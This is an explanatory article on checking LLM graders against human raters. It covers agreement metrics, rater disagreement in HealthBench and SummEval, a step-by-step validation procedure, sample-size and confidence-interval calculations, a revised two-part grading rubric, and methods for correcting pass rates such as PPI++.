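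For ranking graders with a single number, the researchers propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA):

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Gᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Hᵢ), with wᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ − Hᵢ)

For item i, H is the average distance between two raters' scores, and G is the average distance between the grader's score and a rater's. R is the same as G, but for a random scorer that ignores the item and picks each score as often as people use it. A grader no closer to the raters than the random scorer gets 0, and one as close to the raters as they are to each other gets 1.

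The weight w is large when raters agree. If all five possible scores are equally common, the message with scores of 1, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 has an R of 1.6 and an H of 1.2, so its weight is 0.4. A message with six scores of 4 has a weight of 2. Disputed messages make up half of the "Why" data but only 17% of the total weight.

On "Why", GPT-4's HCA was 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8's was 0.76. On readability, the raters' scores were hardly closer to each other than to the random scorer's, so HCA couldn't separate the graders. Even the small model Gemma 7B got 0.79. HCA is useful for ranking graders on the clearer items, but of little use to a developer who needs verdicts on disputed messages.

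### When a rater considers several scores reasonable

All of these comparisons treat a rater's score as their whole opinion, even if the rater had to pick one of several reasonable answers. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced-choice format with response sets, in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

With forced choice, the usual label is the most common answer, though researchers can also record the share of raters who chose each answer. With response sets, they can record the share who accept each answer, and these shares can add up to more than 1.

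Suppose ten people judge whether a chatbot's reply is toxic, and three choose yes and seven choose no. When they can select both, three select only yes, three select only no, and four select both. Two graders answer the same questions many times:

| | Chooses yes when forced | Accepts yes as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 70% |
| Grader A | 20% | 20% |
| Grader B | 60% | 80% |

Grader A matches the majority verdict of "no" under forced choice, and grader B doesn't. But B is much closer to the human raters when measured by response sets, with a squared error of (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 compared with 0.25 for A. If the developer wants to block any reply that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic, only B makes the right decision.

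The forced choices alone don't show how many raters would accept yes. Let β be the probability that someone who chose no would also accept yes. If 30% chose yes and all of them accept it, the share of people who accept yes is 0.3 + 0.7β. In the example β is 4/7, which gives 0.7, but if β were 0, only 30% would accept yes. Researchers can measure β for a language model by asking it to choose one answer and, separately, to mark every answer it accepts. On the fluency of news summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

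The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. When tested on filtering outputs and estimating how common a property is, graders chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In one example from the project's documentation, the standard method ranked the best grader, o3-mini, fourth. In another, a forced-choice measure favored GPT-3.5 Turbo for judging fluency, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet better estimated the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error on a scale from 0 to 1.

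However, the researchers calculated the response sets from existing forced choices instead of collecting them from people. For β, they used a range of values they had measured in language models. The 31% is therefore a worst case, showing how much the format could matter if people resolve such choices the way some models do. The study doesn't establish what β is for human raters.

A developer can find out by asking raters for both kinds of answer on a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items answered both ways were enough to choose graders almost as well as with the true β. Guerdan and colleagues also recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible, so that all raters who accept both answers record this the same way.

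### Physicians who disagreed about the same reply

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians on whether replies in medical conversations met given criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where each case is a combination of one conversation, one reply and one criterion.

Differences in leniency between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and differences between criteria account for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as disagreement specific to each case.

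That overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for how good each reply is. When all the physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, the difference is still counted in the 81.8%. Their figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians disagree about 22% of the time, and for yes-or-no verdicts the variance within a case is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Roughly 60% of the variance therefore comes from physicians judging the same case differently, and a little over 20% from real differences between cases.

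The more useful result concerns missing information. For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had labelled the kind of uncertainty involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often when medicine had no clear answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. They disagreed twice as often when the user had left something out. Adding the missing details to the test conversations might reduce that disagreement, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the analysis doesn't seem to adjust for which criteria the physicians applied. Criteria about whether a reply asks for the right information had the highest rate of disagreement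 in the dataset, at 30.0%. The labels also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Developers can't easily tell from the text of a case whether it is disputed. A model that used features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50, and models based on the meaning of the text did no better than guessing. For now, the only dependable way to find a disputed case is to have more than one person grade it.

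### Whether the majority label is a fair target

A majority or median label is useful because it cancels out raters' slips of attention and gives developers the single verdict they eventually need to accept or reject an answer. A grader shouldn't get credit for siding with a careless minority. The HealthBench results also suggest that some disagreement comes from gaps in the test material, not from opposing views of good medicine.

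But a majority can depend on who was on the panel. A different third examiner might have given the strict reading of the Thai bar-exam answer a majority. In HealthBench, 94.1% of the cases have only two physicians, so there is no majority when they disagree.

A grader can look useful or useless depending on which panel of raters it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, which three experts and five crowdworkers had scored separately. Scores from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' mean scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

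Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't scoring at random. But the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the model's did. The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they would be a poor basis for comparing summarization systems. Narayanan can't say why the panels differed. Expertise may not be the only reason, because the experts saw one another's first-round scores before their final round and the crowdworkers didn't.

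More ratings from the same kind of people would make each panel's average more stable, but they wouldn't remove the difference between the two averages. A developer has to decide whose judgment the grader should reproduce before a majority label means much.

Within one panel, the label is fairest when the raters share a standard and differ only through noise. To check this, the developer can have the same raters score some items again without seeing their earlier scores. If they contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise and the median of several ratings is a good target. If they repeat their own scores and still differ from each other, the median is a compromise that may match nobody's standard, and the developer should keep the separate ratings. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so it isn't yet possible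 to tell how much of their disagreement is noise and how much comes from different standards.

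## What the cases share and how to test a grader before relying on it

In the eight main cases, the remedies that brought graders closer to human raters mostly used material supplied by people, such as scored examples or a sample of human scores. Remedies that used only the graders' own outputs mostly made the graders more consistent.

| Case | Cause of disagreement | Visible symptom | Test that isolates it | Remedy tried | Effect on agreement with people |
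|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | No rule for an omitted citation | Examiners split widely on three essays | Add the citation and rescore (nobody has run this) | None | – |
| *Agreement Without Alignment* | Clauses with several readings | Graders disagree with each other | Rewrite contested clauses and, separately, random ones | Rewriting without human labels | None detected; consistency rose on one dataset of three |
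| Huynh and colleagues | Missing examples and context | Grader and raters order essays differently | Same rubric with and without the additions | Three examples plus context | Better for GPT-4o on essays, mixed for Llama |
| Dev and colleagues | Prompts that depart from the experts' rubric | Low error on synthetic data, higher error on real responses | Same model with the plain rubric | Four elaborate designs | Usually worse than the plain rubric |
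| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Probably an unstated standard | Different graders make the same errors | Give the bare criteria to untrained people (nobody has run this) | Adding one level to every score | Better on some datasets, worse on others |
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | Severity | Similar correlations, very different averages | Mean signed difference from human scores | Adding a constant | Smaller errors, same order |
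| *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* | Other criteria in the prompt | A verdict changes when the list changes | Grade the criterion alone and in the list | Training on separate verdicts | Not measured; consistency rose for some models |
| *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* | Raters disagree with one another | Grader seems to beat people on disputed items | Put a person in the grader's place | Newer models | No consistent gain |

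The main exception is sending each criterion in a separate request. It adds no human information, but it usually improved agreement with human scores in Huynh and colleagues' study.

### Conflicting results on examples

Examples helped GPT-4o on student essays, but the tuned RAND prompts, which also contained examples, usually did worse than the plain rubric. Much of this difference could come from who scored the examples. People scored the essays in Huynh and colleagues' prompts, whereas models supplied most of the example scores in the RAND study and in Lail and Markham's trial. In that trial, the gain from examples disappeared after averaging.

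*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) tested human-labelled examples on more tasks. The prompts for four GPT and Gemini models included four randomly chosen examples, each with the raters' majority label. The paper's main measure is the probability that a grader matches the other raters at least as well as a randomly chosen rater does. Across five datasets, adding the examples raised this probability in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two.

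The gains were largest on the SummEval news summaries, where the four models rose from 0.43–0.53 to 0.74–0.79. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the graders' spread of scores closer to the raters', so a statistical correction might have achieved some of the same gain. On ratings of chatbots' emotional support for queer youth, Gemini 1.5 Flash improved from 0.74 to 0.83, while GPT-4o fell from 0.82 to 0.75. Human-scored examples are therefore worth trying, but a developer has to test them with the particular grader and criterion.

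### Conflicting results on splitting criteria

Studies that seem to disagree about splitting criteria often tested different changes. Huynh and colleagues sent existing criteria in separate requests without changing the standard. The RAND study's criteria decomposition also changed the criteria and their weights, so the graders applied a different standard from the experts. That design's poor results are a reason to keep the experts' rubric, but they aren't evidence against separate requests.

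Some of the conflict is real, though. The RAND list-of-items design also had the grader judge one item at a time, but it did worse than the plain rubric on the DNA-ordering logs. On essays, GPT-4o's overall score sometimes agreed with the raters better than its combined criterion scores did, partly because of the rule for combining them. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their Autorubric software in several settings on three model families and concluded that no single set of remedies suits every grader.

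A developer who wants to know what to fix in an answer needs separate scores. If only the overall score matters, it makes sense to test both versions and keep the simpler one unless the other is clearly better.

### A test sequence

The steps below start with the human raters, because a grader can't agree with all of them if they disagree with each other. The developer changes one thing at a time to see which change helps.

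1. **Have at least two people score the same sample blind.** They shouldn't see each other's scores or the grader's. Three people are better, since the next step compares one rater with the others. Set aside part of the sample for step 7. If the raters disagree, the rubric may be ambiguous or they may hold different standards. With "Rate from 1 to 5 how clear and accurate the answer is", one rater may picture a baker and another a child. Settle this before changing the grader.

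2. **Compare the grader with a held-out rater.** If the raters agree with each other and the grader agrees with none of them, suspect an unstated standard or a model error. If the grader does as well as the held-out rater, these labels probably can't show whether a better prompt would help.

3. **Sort the errors by criterion and score level, keeping their direction.** Errors in the same direction on every criterion suggest severity. Errors on a single criterion or level suggest a problem with its description. If the worst errors are on answers that are clear but wrong, the prompt has probably combined two qualities. It also helps to check features such as length. The model that Maia Polo and colleagues use to correct scores can include such features and test whether each one shifts the grader's scores away from the human scores.

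4. **Paraphrase the rubric.** First send the original prompt several times to measure random variation. If paraphrases change the scores by more than that, the grader is sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter, and the clause may be ambiguous. Two or three paraphrases give only a rough estimate. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated studies with three phrasings of one instruction. The reliability estimates for the same grader mostly fell anywhere between 0.67 and 0.99.

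5. **Reorder the criteria, then send them separately.** If the verdicts change by more than they do in repeated runs, suspect interference. If a verdict is wrong even when the criterion is alone in the prompt, the grader may be judging the wrong quality. Hu and colleagues' method can check this: damage one quality of a good answer and see which scores fall.

6. **Add examples that people have scored.** Improvement on similar answers suggests that the rubric had left out a boundary or a rule. Shuffle the examples too. If the scores follow the most recent example, the grader is copying its level.

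7. **Confirm the final prompt on the untouched items.** If most of the gain disappears, the changes fitted the first sample and not the raters' standard.

8. **Repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.** Use the same human-scored items each time, and check the average score as well as the correlation.

### How many items to score

Suppose the grader and the raters agree on 85 of 100 items. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p from n items, the Wilson interval, is

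[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a grader agrees with human raters on 85 out of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate is 77% to 91%. A developer who needs at least 80% agreement can't tell from this sample whether the grader is good enough. With agreement on 340 out of 400 items, the interval is 81% to 88%.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Ten answers to each of ten questions usually provide less information than one answer to each of 100 questions, because a grader that misunderstands a question may misgrade all ten answers to it.

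Rare verdicts need a larger sample. If the raters failed only 10 of the 100 answers and the grader caught seven of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The developer can add answers that are likely to fail, but the enlarged sample's pass rate then no longer estimates the overall pass rate.

A comparison of two prompts on the same items depends only on the verdicts that change. Suppose that, on 100 items, a new prompt corrects 12 verdicts and makes five others wrong, raising agreement from 78% to 85%. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time, so the improvement could be luck.

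### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a grader is good enough to replace a person, which an agreement figure doesn't show. The test needs at least three raters and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time. On each item, it measures how closely the grader matches the remaining raters and how closely the left-out rater does. Let d be 1 if the left-out rater is closer, −1 if the grader is closer, and 0 if they tie. The test statistic over n items is

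t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average of d, s is its standard deviation, and ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the grader. The grader beats a rater if t is negative enough to be statistically significant after a correction for running several tests. It passes overall if it beats at least half of the raters, which means two out of three.

For example, suppose that on 100 items the left-out rater is closer on 25, the grader is closer on 20, and they tie on 55. Then d̄ is 0.05 and s is about 0.67. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 when the raters are experts. With that value, t = −0.15/0.067, or about −2.2, and the p-value is 0.014. If the other two raters give similar results, the grader passes. With ε at 0.1, the value they use for crowdworkers, t is −0.7 and the grader fails.

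In this example the grader passes even though the person was closer more often. Passing therefore means that the grader isn't much worse than a rater, and ε sets how much worse it can be. A developer should choose ε before seeing the results, and a smaller value makes sense where mistakes are serious.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a grader is bad, because a small sample or inconsistent raters can also cause a failure. With ε at 0.1, the best graders typically needed 100 to 150 items to pass.

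The average advantage, which is the probability that a grader matches the other raters at least as well as a person does, can also mislead. On SummEval without examples, the small model Mistral 7B had the highest average advantage, at 0.62, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.12. GPT-4o had an average advantage of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.54. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced labels, since a grader can match most raters just by giving the most common score.

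Results also differed between criteria. No grader passed on SummEval as a whole without examples. Most still passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A developer who ran the test separately for each criterion would see which scores still need a person.

### Error rates for each criterion

Some reliability statistics need no human labels, but they can reflect the test material more than the grader. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had built the answers from known statements, so the correct verdicts were certain. KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations that held Claude's error rate fixed, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

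Error rates against known labels are more informative. Claude was wrong on 4.7% of verdicts, but it accepted 10.4% of the statements absent from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those present. In one case, it credited an answer about refrigerators with describing an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. A developer who looked only at the overall error rate would miss that the grader is lenient.

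Five of the 130 checklist lines also accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. If the errors had fallen at random, the five worst lines would have had roughly 15. It is sensible to start by rewriting those five lines, but each line had only about 14 verdicts, so the developer should collect more answers before trusting the error rate for any one line.

The results should also include outputs that the grader fails to score. Claude's response was unreadable for 30 of the 210 answers. With a pass mark of five statements, its decisions were right for 92.8% of the answers it scored, but for only 79.5% of all 210 if unreadable responses count as errors.

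### The repaired prompt

The one-line prompt about clear and accurate answers needs to be split into two prompts, one for clarity and one for accuracy. The prompts below are for answers about why bread rises, and the developer accepts an answer only if it scores at least 4 on both.

| | Clarity prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Score how easily the reader could follow the answer. The reader is an adult who has never baked and knows only school science. Ignore whether the facts are right. | Score whether the factual claims are true, using the attached reference. Ignore the writing, and don't deduct for missing facts. |
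| 5 | The reader could follow everything. | Every claim is true. |
| 4 | The reader would miss only details that the main explanation doesn't need. | Only details that the main explanation doesn't need are false. |
| 3 | The reader would miss one step of the main explanation. | One step of the main explanation is false. |
| 2 | The reader would miss several steps but still get the main point. | Several steps are false, but at least one is true. |
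| 1 | The reader wouldn't get the main point. | Every step is false. |
| Cannot tell | The answer is cut off or isn't in English. | The answer makes no factual claims, or the reference doesn't settle a claim that could change the score. |
| Example of a low 4 | "Yeast eats sugar in the dough and gives off gas. The stretchy dough traps it and swells. Strong flour works best." | "Yeast, a type of bacterium, gives off carbon dioxide. The dough traps the gas and swells." |
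| Example of a high 3 | "Yeast eats sugar in the dough and gives off gas. The gluten network retains it, so the dough swells." | "Yeast gives off helium. The dough traps the gas and swells." |

The examples show what separates a passing answer from a failing one. A beginner may not know what "strong flour" is but can follow the explanation without it, whereas "gluten network" is part of the explanation. Calling yeast a bacterium is a mistake (it's a fungus) that leaves the explanation intact, but naming helium as the gas makes the explanation wrong. The scores here are invented, and a developer should use examples that the raters have scored.

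The clearly written helium answer now gets 5 for clarity and 3 for accuracy. A muddled but correct answer might get 2 for clarity and 5 for accuracy. The old prompt could have given both answers a 3.

The developer also has to decide how to score a criterion when the grader answers "cannot tell". Autorubric can skip the criterion, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. Skipping is risky here, because a clear answer with uncheckable facts would get full marks on clarity alone. Sending these answers to a person is safer.

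This prompt still has to go through steps 2 to 7, because it is more elaborate than the original and could be worse.

### Comparison with Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic's guide from January 2026 supports most of these repairs. It recommends structured rubrics, a separate grader for each dimension, and letting a grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. It also advises using code instead of a model wherever possible. For example, a program could check whether the bread answer stays under a word limit, but not whether a beginner could follow it.

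Anthropic also advises developers to read many transcripts and grades, which can expose faults that statistics miss. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. An Anthropic researcher found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it required "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to less restrictive software for running the model. Because the two changes were made together, it isn't clear how much of the low score was due to the grader.

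Anthropic's guidance is less specific about comparing graders with people. It recommends close calibration with human experts but gives no sample size, held-out comparison or acceptable error rate. It suggests starting an evaluation with 20 to 50 tasks, which may be enough to notice large changes in an agent but is too few to validate a grader precisely. If a grader agrees with people on 42 of 50 items, the 95% confidence interval for its agreement rate is 71% to 92%.

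Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once the system is robust. A new version of the grader is a good reason for another review. Anthropic's guide also lists consensus among several models as a grading method, but such consensus can't replace comparing the grader's scores with human ratings.

### Correcting a pass rate

Even a validated grader can give the wrong pass rate for a chatbot. Suppose it passes 95% of the answers that people would pass (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of those that people would fail (its specificity). If θ is the true pass rate, the grader passes good answers at a rate of θ × sensitivity and bad ones at a rate of (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity). The observed pass rate is therefore

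observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader passes 65% of answers, the corrected rate is (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.35/0.65, or about 54%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 538 are good and 462 are bad. The grader passes 511 of the good ones and 139 of the bad ones, for a total of 650.

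The formula assumes that the human labels are correct, that the grader is better than chance, and that its sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones. The share of good answers may differ between the two sets.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate the uncertainty. With n graded answers, m₁ labelled good answers and m₀ labelled bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

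[observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labels of each kind, the 54% estimate has a 95% interval of about 45% to 62%. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Grading an unlimited number of answers would reduce the margin of error only from 8.6 points to 7.3.

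A developer could do better here without the grader. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers, the estimated share of passes would have a margin of error of about 6.9 points. The correction becomes worthwhile with a better grader, since a specificity of 0.95 would bring the corrected estimate's margin down to 4.8 points.

It can also be worthwhile if the developer reuses the same labels for many chatbots, but that is risky. Suppose a second chatbot also has a true pass rate of 54%, but its mistakes are more persuasive, so the grader's specificity on its answers is only 0.50. The grader would pass 74% of them. Correcting that figure with the old specificity of 0.70 gives 68%, so the second chatbot would look 14 points better than the first, although they are equally good.

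Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. The study uses J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, to measure how well a grader separates good answers from bad. On biology questions, the grader Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one correction for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

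Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. If it includes zero, that doesn't prove they can, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ was more dependable. It starts from the pass rate that people gave a sample of the model's answers, then adjusts it:

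θ = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all the new answers − grader's pass rate on the sample)

The method chooses λ to minimize the variance of the estimate. If the grader is good, the many unlabelled answers make the estimate more precise. If it is useless, λ is close to zero, and the estimate is simply the pass rate from the human labels. The drawback is that each new model needs its own labelled sample.
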